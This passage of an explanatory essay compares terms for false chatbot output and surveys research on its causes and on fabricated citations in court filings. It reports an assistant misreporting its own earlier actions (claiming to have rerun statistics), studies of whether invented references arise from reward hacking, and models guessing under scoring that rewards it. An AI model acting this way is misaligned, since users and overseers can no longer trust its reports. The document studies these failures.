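| Hallucination | Chatbots have no conscious perception | People hallucinate while perceiving, but a chatbot produces language, which is a kind of action | Definitions differ between fields, cultures and periods |
| Confabulation | Chatbots have no personal past to remember and do not try to make sense of their lives | No separate objection | The word can refer to memory, to language or to poorly supported beliefs |
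| Bullshit | Chatbots have no agenda | No separate objection | No separate objection |

Limiting "confabulation" to false memories of one's own life would make the source clearer but worsen the first problem, because a chatbot has no such life to misremember. This objection is weakest for error 6, in which the assistant misreports its own earlier actions.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater's "soft bullshit" seems to need less of a mind, since it requires only indifference to truth. Pantsar and Fabry answer that the definition of soft bullshit still refers to the speaker's agenda. They also think the argument for "hard bullshit", which requires an intention to mislead, changes the subject, first from intentions that ChatGPT has to intentions that people can ascribe to it, and then from ChatGPT to its developers. They know of no evidence that the developers set out to deceive users about what ChatGPT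 is for.

The test for an unclear source seems too strict. People who disagree about hell still understand "life is hell", because the metaphor uses only the part they agree on. Similarly, a reader only needs to know that a hallucination seems real but isn't.

The similarity test is more useful, but every metaphor leaves something out, so it matters whether the omission misleads people. Someone who thinks that a chatbot hallucinates may assume that it normally perceives the world and occasionally has a breakdown, and may then trust any answer that doesn't look strange.

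### Whether it is only a manner of speaking

Pantsar and Fabry consider the objection that metaphors are harmless if they help at least some people. They give four replies:

- Supporters of each metaphor criticize the others, so they evidently think the choice is important.
- Metaphors influence how researchers understand a new subject, and a bad one can hide the relevant facts.
- Some people may take the words literally. Almost everyone knows that a thermostat has no desires, but people may be less sure about a chatbot, and may rely on it for emotional advice as if it understood them.
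- Talking about people and machines in the same way may make it harder to see the abilities and limits of either.

The first reply shows only that writers care about the choice. The third and fourth are predictions about how words affect readers, so they need evidence.

Another objection is that the metaphors rely on everyday meanings, not on definitions from philosophy or psychiatry. Pantsar and Fabry reply that researchers should use the more precise concepts. They add that everyday meanings vary too, since studies have found that people understand even "pain" and "lying" differently. This argument seems too broad, because it would also imply that nobody could usefully call a tax rise painful.

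Gunkel and Coghlan objected to "bullshit" because it humanizes the model, but according to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), they defend metaphorical language and consider "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt. Pantsar and Fabry don't object to all metaphors either, but they do object to assuming that chatbot mistakes require one. They ask what would be lost if people simply called an output "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or "wrong".

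### Error and mistake

"Error" and "mistake" are the plainest replacements. The education nonprofit Digital Promise prefers "mistake". The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List* recommends replacing "hallucinate" where possible with terms such as "factual error", "incorrect assertion" and "inaccurate information". It also suggests "false positive", which would cause new confusion because the phrase already means a test result that wrongly indicates something is present.

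Some critics consider even "mistake" too human. Bender and Inie write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that AI does not make "mistakes". Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie is a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen who studies how people use technology. Their later guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), replaces "model mistakes" with "model errors". The distinction has some basis in ordinary English, since a mistake usually involves someone's misjudgment and a rounding error doesn't.

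Pantsar and Fabry, who use "mistake", doubt "error" for a different reason. In software, they explain, "error" typically refers to a flaw in a program's development, and "bug" to a failure to run as the programmers intended. A chatbot that gives a false date is usually running as intended. Its training finds patterns that usually give correct answers, so some wrong answers are to be expected. They think "issue" may be more accurate, but it could also mean a slow connection or a billing problem. "Factual error" is clearer because it means that the answer is wrong without implying anything about the code.

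The main disadvantage of "error" is that it doesn't convey that a wrong answer can look right, since the word applies equally to an obvious typing mistake. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers became worse at recognizing errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. The paper also warns that phrases such as "I am sure" significantly increase users' trust.

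Users may also react differently to different kinds of wrong answer. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, classified people's reactions to three kinds of error and found distrust in 17.5% of reactions to a hallucination and 9.2% of reactions to a factual error. The study compared errors, not names for them, so the difference can't be attributed to the word "hallucination". But the result suggests that a single label could hide a difference users care about.

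But "hallucination" may already have lost this advantage. The digital literacy specialist Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes, calls the word "nearly worthless" in discussions of language models. Caulfield says it first described a very strange, mostly non-humanlike behaviour, and Willison complains that people now apply it to any mistake a model makes. If so, a writer loses little by using "error", and can still give the warning by writing "a convincing but false answer".

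### Undesirable output

Bender and Inie suggest replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output". They class "hallucination" and "goal" as words that attribute thinking to software, and would replace "goal" with "success condition". They want substitutes that need no explanation, and accept that some will be longer and clumsier. Pearson's 2024 essay on the history of "hallucination" had already used the phrase "AI's Undesirable Output" in its subtitle.

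The idea behind the proposal goes back to at least 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers for giving part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" instead, so that they would have to show that it understood something. Bender and Inie similarly want people to describe AI systems by what they use them for. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, cites the research behind their guide, by Inie, Peter Zukerman and Bender, and plans to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" to emphasize that companies sell them for profit.

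Bender and Inie argue that a system produces desirable and undesirable output in the same way, with "no fundamental difference" between them except to the people who interpret them. They are right about the procedure, but correct and incorrect answers can still differ in measurable ways, which is why semantic entropy can detect some errors.

Whether an answer is "undesirable" depends on the user, so the word suits error 2, the correct licence date, which only some users would want. But users can also like false answers, as in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. A customer who is happy with a false claim about a product has no reason to call it undesirable until the product arrives.

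"Undesirable output" also covers much more than falsehood. Pantsar and Fabry list three aims for a chatbot's output: it should be coherent and grammatical, factually correct, and free of offensive or otherwise harmful content. Output that fails any of them is undesirable. A user who reads that an assistant "may produce undesirable output" might therefore expect insults and fail to check the references.

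### Mirage and its scores

Anna Mills, who teaches writing at the College of Marin in California, looked for a replacement more systematically. In December 2023 she asked for suggestions on the social network X, and she eventually listed 84 terms, from "miscalculation" to "yam-splaining". She gave each a score from 0 to 3 on seven criteria. A good term should:

- not imply intent;
- not imply conscious experience;
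- imply that the output is untrue or doesn't match reality;
- imply that the output reflects patterns in the training data;
- imply that the output may go beyond the training data;
- be easy to understand without much explanation;
- be catchy and memorable.

"Data mirage" and "misprediction" tied for first, each with 86% of the possible points. ChatGPT had suggested "data mirage" after Mills gave it her criteria, according to the University of Sussex's *Fakery, Fallacy and Faults, but the AI is no Fraud* (2024).

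Mills and Nate Angell, who runs a communications company, later shortened the term to "AI mirage". On a podcast from information labs, Mills said that "data mirage" would make people think the fault was in the data. She also objected that "hallucination" suggests the problem has a technical fix, much as medication might treat a person's mental illness.

The shorter term scored worse than the word it was meant to replace. The last column of this table recalculates the scores without the two criteria about training data:

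| Term | All seven criteria | Without the two about training data |
|---|---|---|
| Data mirage | 86% | 93% |
| Hallucination | 76% | 80% |
| Fabrication | 76% | 80% |
| AI mirage | 71% | 100% |
| Confabulation | 71% | 73% |
| Error | 67% | 93% |
| Mistake | 67% | 87% |
| Bullshit | 67% | 87% |

"AI mirage" gets full marks on the remaining five criteria, but so do seven other terms, including "malfunction", "untruth" and "AI oopsy". The ranking therefore depends heavily on the choice of criteria, and the scores are one person's judgments. The criteria also omit Mills and Angell's main reason for choosing "mirage". Mills said on the information labs podcast that they came to see during their discussions how important it was that the word "centered human judgment".

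A mirage on a hot road is a real effect of light bending through layers of air, and a camera can record it. The traveller's only mistake is taking it for water. The metaphor thus places the illusion in the reader, not in the model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that "mirage" draws attention to a misleading appearance of understanding or reliability, and adds that alternatives to "hallucination" have metaphorical commitments of their own.

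"Mirage" does fairly well on Pantsar and Fabry's three tests. The source is clear, and the mapping is simple. The hot air corresponds to the model and its prompt, the shimmering patch to the output, and the traveller to the reader. "Mirage" also keeps the warning that is lost with "error". It fits error 3 best, since the reference looks like a real study but isn't one.

The comparison is inexact because a mirage disappears as the traveller approaches, while a reference to a nonexistent study looks just as real on a second reading, and the reader can expose it only by searching elsewhere. A mirage also needs an observer. If a program copies the false figure of 34 patients into a database and nobody reads it, the figure is an error but has not yet created an illusion. The word can also easily go back to describing what the model does, as in Angell's own phrase "when an AI mirages".

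### Errors and irregularities

Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *‘AI lost the prompt!’*, argue that the hundreds of published definitions of AI hallucination all miss the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between two kinds of false statement, errors and irregularities. An error makes sense even though it is wrong, while an irregularity violates a certainty so basic that people normally take it for granted whenever they speak.

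If a friend gives the wrong year for a battle, we can correct it and guess how the confusion arose. If the friend sincerely insists that the Earth did not exist until last Tuesday, we don't know how to correct them, because any evidence we could offer assumes that the world has a past.

All six sample errors are errors in this sense. A user can easily imagine someone misreading 24 as 34 or believing a common misconception. A summary saying that 24 of the 40 patients improved and that none of the 40 had ever existed would be an irregularity. Ariso and Bannister say that such output creates a "grammatical gap" by breaking the certainties that give the words their meaning, so the user can't understand it at all.

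One paper reviews the proposed alternatives to "hallucination" and sets criteria for new terms, which should cover both errors and irregularities. It doesn't claim to settle which term is best. Given its distinction between errors and irregularities, "error" is too narrow by definition. "Mirage" also fits irregularities poorly, because an absurd statement rarely creates a convincing illusion. "Undesirable output" covers both but doesn't separate them. The phrase in the paper's title seems to adapt "lost the plot", which English speakers use for someone who has become confused, so it may bring back the comparison with a mind.

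The distinction could help someone decide what to check, because an irregularity is easy to spot but an ordinary error can pass unnoticed. Ariso and Bannister suggest that the most trustworthy AI systems may be those that recognize the limits of their knowledge, rather than those whose output seems perfect.

However, whether an output makes sense depends partly on what the user knows. Google's search summary about microscopic bees powering computers may have seemed incomprehensible to someone who didn't know that it came from an April Fools' story. Once users know the source, they can recognize the summary as an ordinary error that a gullible person could make. The name "irregularities" also needs explaining, because irregularities in a company's accounts suggest fraud in everyday English. A doctor who hears of irregularities in a trial summary may therefore wrongly suspect fraud.

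### Whether mental words mislead people

Much of the case against mental metaphors depends on their supposed effect on readers. Bender and Inie write that humanlike language promotes misplaced trust and over-reliance. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) calls a humanlike interpretation by non-experts "virtually guaranteed" in the contexts where people use such terms. The United Nations University article on "hallucination" says the metaphor slows progress toward more reliable AI.

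An experiment by two of these critics and their colleagues supports their view less than one might expect. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, surveyed 954 people about eight pairs of fictional AI products, such as two tutoring apps or two systems for legal advice. Each product had two short descriptions, one humanizing and one plain. Each participant saw one product in a pair with its humanizing description and the other with its plain one, chosen at random. Participants then said which product they would be more likely to trust as a user, which would give better output for its users, or both.

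People picked the humanized product as the one they would trust in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51.0%), and as the one with better output in 2,529 of 4,968 (50.9%). Neither result differs significantly from an even split. If the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, so any overall effect in this setting was probably small.

Inie and colleagues used four kinds of humanizing language, which described a product as thinking, as acting independently, in biological terms or as communicating. Between the first study and the second, they switched the kind of language used for each product. The table shows how often people chose the humanized version when asked which product they would trust:

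| Products | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems and personal assistants | Thinking: 56.5% | Acting: 55.0% |
| Autonomous vehicles and drones | Acting: 47.3% | Biology: 49.2% |
| Legal advice and health diagnosis | Biology: 47.6% | Communicating: 51.1% |
| Tutoring and shopping | Communicating: 51.6% | Thinking: 49.8% |

The first row is the most informative. In the first study, words about thinking seemed to increase trust. In the second, they had no such effect on tutoring and shopping products, while recommendation systems and personal assistants kept nearly the same advantage with words about acting. The researchers suggest that people may prefer humanizing descriptions of these products, whatever kind of humanizing words are used.

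Age also made a difference to personal trust, with people aged 61 to 65 clearly preferring the humanized versions. But the researchers tested many groups and products, so a few significant results could be due to chance. They found no significant association with gender, education, socio-economic status or knowledge of computers.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) may cite this study for the opposite conclusion. It lists a 2024 paper by Inie and colleagues among works that associate humanlike perceptions of AI with inappropriate trust. If that paper is the same study, its background section discusses this risk, but the experiment didn't show the effect overall.

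The experiment is a limited test of "hallucination" because participants read about imaginary products and never saw an answer from one. The humanizing words also described what the products could do, and a word for a failure might have the opposite effect. "This assistant hallucinates" compares software to a person just as "this assistant understands you" does, but it sounds like a warning rather than a recommendation.

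Longer messages do seem to change what people believe about AI models. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and Kim (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A second study with 604 people repeated this result.

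Chen and colleagues describe the videos' effects on people's reliance on a model's factual answers as "nuanced", so believing that a model has a mind doesn't necessarily lead people to rely on it more. A video about companionship is also a much stronger influence than one word in a warning.

A single name can affect people's expectations when it describes the whole system. Bender and Inie mention research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models". This research is closer to the dispute over "hallucination" because it compares names, but those names set expectations for everything a system does, not just its failures.

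No published experiment seems to compare "hallucination" directly with "error", "mirage" or another term to see which makes people trust a model more. Researchers could give people a set of chatbot answers, some false, and vary only whether they warn that the assistant "may hallucinate", "may make errors" or "may produce mirages". They should count both the false answers that people accept and the true ones that people reject, because otherwise a word that made people distrust everything would look like the best choice.

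## Whether different kinds of error have different causes

The main argument for specific terms is that they help developers fix models, because errors that look alike can have different causes and need different remedies. An assistant that names the wrong target for a drug may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it and failed to produce it. Training on more text could help in the first case but would probably be wasted in the second, and a developer who calls both errors "hallucination" has no reason to check which one occurred.

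The rival view is that all these errors come from a single process, predicting likely text. Bender and Inie, like Hicks, Humphries and Slater, stress that the same process produces both true and false statements. If that is the whole explanation, one word may be enough for all the false statements.

### From predicting text to making errors

The most developed case for a shared cause is a mathematical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post on tests that reward guessing. The paper treats hallucinations as ordinary statistical errors and compares writing valid statements with judging whether a statement is valid. It proves that if a well-calibrated model would be poor at judging validity, it will also write falsehoods.

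The judging test is an even mix of true statements from the training text and random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take it. The tester counts a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The result is

*g* ≥ 2*j* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here *g* is the share of falsehoods in what the model writes, *j* is the share of judgments it gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. *δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. It is small if the model is well calibrated.

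Both kinds of misjudgment lead the model to write falsehoods. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements that are common in the training text, a calibrated model must still give all the statements it rejects together about the same total probability as the text does. The true ones can take up only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the judging test.

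Suppose a model misjudges 15% of statements about birthdays. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. If *δ* is 0.02, at least 27% of the model's answers will be false.

Ordinary training on text keeps *δ* small, because the model could otherwise improve its predictions by raising or lowering the probabilities of all the accepted statements together. The argument therefore predicts errors even if the training text contains none, but it applies only to base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable in general, because a program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

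### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Error 3, the nonexistent study, also changes on every run.

How often a base model has to guess such facts depends on how many its training text leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how many are missing from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times and two other people's once each. Two mentions out of ten are of people who appear once, so about 20% of further mentions will probably be of people who haven't appeared at all, and the model can only guess their birthdays. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear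 once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The approximation is less accurate for smaller collections of text. The paper's full formula gives a minimum of 18% for a perfectly calibrated model with 100 million training examples, but only 8% with one million.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave an earlier version of the argument that did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". As *Innovation* (2026) explains, its simplest form assumes that any statement missing from the training text is as likely to be true as any other. This assumption is nearly right for birthdays but less accurate for drug targets, because the ending of a drug's name often indicates how the drug works.

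Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to causes other than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, although the word was in the prompt. The model receives the word in four pieces (D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D. More training text about birthdays would not teach a model to count letters. Kalai and colleagues also list misconceptions copied from the training text, questions unlike any in training, and problems that are too hard to compute. So even the leading argument for a shared cause includes several causes.

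### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to decline when it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this. They reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may score "I don't know" below an answer that contains a hallucination.

OpenAI's post illustrates the problem with the SimpleQA scores of two of its models from 2025. The last row of the table shows what would happen if each wrong answer cost one point:

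| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, one-point penalty | −4 | −51 |

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state a confidence threshold, *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 90% makes a wrong answer cost nine points. (The paper gives a penalty of two points for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives three.)

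This remedy provides the best practical reason for grouping errors together, since one change in scoring could discourage wrong birthdays, invented studies and many other guesses. It would do less to prevent error 4, the common misconception, because a model may give the misconception a probability high enough to pass the threshold.

The evidence that scoring causes errors is still indirect. In a talk on the paper, co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The two models in the table also differ in ways other than their willingness to guess, and the figures can't show why one declines to answer more often.

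In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested a similar idea on invented references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to capture. If human raters prefer answers that look well sourced and don't check the sources, training on their ratings could favour invented references. Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about law, science and medicine and gave them to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none.

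Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. A request for citations sharply increased it in the further-trained models but reduced it in the three base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. However, Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, and this did not happen, even after Naboulsi added three more versions. Models that have simply learned to follow instructions might also invent references when a user asks for them. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

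### Missing facts and errors despite knowledge

In 2024, Adi Simhi and colleagues proposed a way to separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors a model makes despite having the knowledge. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) developed this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each model answered every question six times. If all six answers were wrong, the researchers counted the knowledge as missing. If all six were right, they changed the text around the question and looked for new errors.

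Some of the errors followed harmless changes to the prompt. Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and accurate. This is much like error 5, in which the assistant gets the drug's target wrong under only one wording.

The researchers then tried to correct both types of error by steering. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal states for correct and incorrect answers, and added this difference to its internal states while it was answering. Steering supplies no new facts, so they expected it to help only when the model already had the correct fact.

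| | Missing knowledge | Error despite knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| How common on TriviaQA | 29–32% of all questions | 4–6% of questions the model could answer |
| How common on Natural Questions | 60–64% of all questions | 7–14% of questions the model could answer |
| Errors on TriviaQA corrected by steering | 5–7% | 13–21% |

The difference in correction appeared with every model and every kind of prompt, which supports the distinction. But steering failed to correct at least 79% of the errors made despite knowledge. It also corrected some errors that it should not have been able to correct if the knowledge had really been missing. Questions that a model has answered correctly six times are easier for it, so difficulty might partly explain the difference.

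Confidence didn't separate the two types. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had described errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer. In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors despite knowledge were of this kind, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. A larger Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, showed similar levels of certainty. Methods that make a model decline to answer when it is uncertain performed much worse on these errors than on hallucinations in general. A developer therefore can't assume that a confident error is a falsehood the model has learned.

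### Recall in larger models

Evidence from recent, much larger models supports the same distinction. In the test by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 often failed to recall facts they had stored, and they could not recall 11% to 12% of the facts even when they reasoned in writing. Failures of recall made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not stored fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest, while poor recall caused a growing share of the remaining errors. Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models or more training text for missing facts, and better further training or reasoning for facts a model has stored but can't recall. Their results support this distinction, since reasoning recovered a much smaller share of the facts a model had not stored (at most about 20%) than of stored facts.

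These results complicate the argument from rare facts, because they show that rarity can make a fact hard to recall even when the model has stored it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, almost as many as from popular pages (99.5%). But without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts from rarely visited pages, compared with 84.6% from popular ones. The results are still consistent with Kalai and colleagues, because other websites copy Wikipedia widely, so its facts are unlikely to appear only once in the training text.

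Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on the direction of the question. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first concert but not which band first played at that club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. When the models chose from several options, the reverse questions were no harder, so the models had stored the link between the two names.

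Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the step at which a model loses the right answer. They tested models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions such as where a person was born. In a substantial share of the failures, they could read the first token (a word or part of a word) of the right answer from the model's intermediate calculations, but a wrong token had a higher score at the end. In most of the models, raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers gave it the highest score in the majority of failures.

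Yet most of the full answers were still wrong after this correction, so the first piece is only part of the problem. Ruscio and Thompson also warn that reasonable methods give different results about which facts a model has available. They describe what a particular method can read from the model rather than say that the model "knows" the answer.

### A familiar name

A model can also answer wrongly because it recognizes a name but lacks the fact it was asked for. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced an error of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified groups of internal signals, worked out what each group responded to, and strengthened or weakened the groups to see how the answer changed.

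Researchers were surprised to find that Claude declines to answer by default. Any user's question activates a group of "can't answer" signals, and if the question is about someone familiar, "known answer" signals switch them off. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologized and said it could find no record of such a person. Asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" signals for the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

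The same mechanism can fail without interference. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the default of declining, although Claude didn't have the right answer. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" signals, Claude declined. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

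This is a better explanation than missing knowledge alone for why a model invents an answer about one person but declines to answer about another. It also suggests a repair, making the default depend on whether the model has the requested fact and not just on whether it recognizes the name. But the evidence comes from a few prompts, and the researchers often had to make large changes to the signals. Strengthening the "unknown name" signals did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers acknowledge that they found only part of the mechanism.

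### Signals of truth or of recall

Other researchers have trained simple classifiers to tell a model's correct answers from its false ones by its internal state, as in Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. If models had a general signal for falsehood, that would be a reason to treat all false answers as one kind of error.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that these signals mostly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in the training text. This link helps a model say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, but it can also lead the model to say he was born there. The two answers look much the same inside the model, while a guess of "Portland" for a person it has learned nothing about looks different.

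The researchers collected 12,293 answers from Llama-3-8B and the same number from Mistral-7B. For each false answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person or thing in the question and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. They called the error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" if it was not. The results for Llama were:

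| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Detection score, where 0.5 is guessing | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Share the model declined after training on errors of the same type | 33% | 82% |

The signals that earlier studies linked to truth therefore worked well only on unassociated errors. The version of the model trained on unassociated errors to decline questions also declined 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly.

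Associated errors were the less common type, but they made up 14% of the answers about the most popular subjects and only 1% of those about the least popular. Users probably ask about popular subjects more often, so these errors, which are the hardest to detect, may be more common in everyday use than in the test. Error 4 is probably an associated error if the misconception comes from a strong link in the training text. The study covers only short factual statements, so it can't show whether the same division applies to summaries or long answers.

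### One pressure and several mechanisms

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Training that rewards plausible text and confident guesses can encourage many kinds of error, while the immediate cause of a particular error may be a missing fact, poor recall or a familiar name. Similarly, smoking raises the risk of both small-cell and non-small-cell lung cancer, which doctors treat differently. A campaign against smoking can prevent both, but a patient who already has one needs a more specific diagnosis.

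The sample errors show how far a shared remedy would go. The causes below are the most probable ones, since nobody can diagnose an invented error:

| Sample error | Probable immediate cause | Would credit for "I don't know" help? | More specific remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 34 patients instead of 24 | Poor use of a figure in the prompt | Little, if the model gives 34 a high probability | Check each figure against the report |
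| 3. A different nonexistent study on each run | No suitable study to recall, and a request for one | Yes | Search a library catalogue |
| 4. The same misconception under every wording | A falsehood in the training text | Little, if the model is confident | Correct the training text or train the model further |
| 5. Wrong drug target under one wording | Poor recall | Partly, by replacing a wrong answer with none | Let the model reason before it answers |
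| 6. Claim to have rerun the statistics | Unclear without more tests | Little, since the log already settles the question | Compare the claim with the log |

Error 2, the correct licence date, needs no explanation for a falsehood, only for why the assistant went beyond the report.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* supports an arrangement like this. It predicts that the word "hallucination" will survive and proposes defining it precisely and dividing it into components. An umbrella word is useful for discussing the pressure from training and the change in scoring that might relieve it, but it is too broad to show a developer whether to add facts, improve recall or correct the training text.

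The boundaries between the mechanisms are gradual. Cheang and colleagues divide errors at the average effect for correct answers, so some correct answers must also fall on the "unassociated" side. Ruscio and Thompson measure a difference between two scores, which can be large or tiny. Fewer than 6% of the questions in *HACK* got both right and wrong answers, which suggests a sharper division, but each model answered each question only six times, with little randomness. Kim and colleagues also found types of error that responded differently to repair, but how they labelled an error depended on which prompts they tried. Causes can also combine, as when a user asks for a reference on an obscure subject and mentions a famous researcher.

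The evidence is also uneven. The distinction between storage and recall has the best support, because Calderon and colleagues tested it on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as well as on small models, though only with facts from Wikipedia. Most of the evidence on steering, internal signals and wrong answers to questions a model can answer correctly comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The evidence for the familiar-name mechanism comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Developers of current models would have to repeat these tests before relying on the same categories. This applies particularly to assistants that search the web, because their false answers may come from a bad source or a poor search instead of the model's memory.

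## Specific names in use in law, publishing, medicine and software

Outside the laboratory, people can rarely find out why a model made an error. A judge or a journal editor usually sees only the finished document and may not know which model helped write it. So the names that lawyers, editors and doctors use mostly describe what is wrong with the document. These names are useful when they help someone find or correct the error.

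### Faulty citations in court

The best public record of these errors comes from law. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database of court cases in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem. By late November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material. He labels each error by what went wrong and what it affected, such as "fabricated case law". For *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, he lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law. For *Coomer v. Lindell*, a 2025 case in Colorado, he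 lists four fabrications, two false quotations and five misrepresentations. False quotations and misrepresentations therefore make up 15 of the 29 errors in these two cases. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) found, though, that invented citations were the most common kind of error in the database as a whole up to December 2025.

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found no steady improvement up to late 2025. They gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of ChatGPT. The share of faulty citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version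 of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. More careful lawyers or a delay in finding recent decisions could also explain the fall in cases.

Liu and colleagues' percentages cover only citations to cases that don't exist and citations that combine one case's name with another's reference number. A model could score better on this measure while misrepresenting real cases as often as before.

### Why a judge needs the distinction

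In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Nadia Hicks (2026) matches four kinds of error to the checks that can catch them. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records.

| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | A search in a free database |
| A real case that does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
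| A real case that a court has overturned or set aside | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a case |
| A needless concession or a dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The last error may harm a client more than an invented case would, but most definitions of hallucination exclude it because it doesn't have to involve a false statement.

The kind of error also determines what counts as a correction. Removing invented quotations or cases is not enough if the filing keeps the unsupported claims that went with them. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a revised filing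 deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that went with them. The court called this a coverup, according to the legal data company Vaquill.

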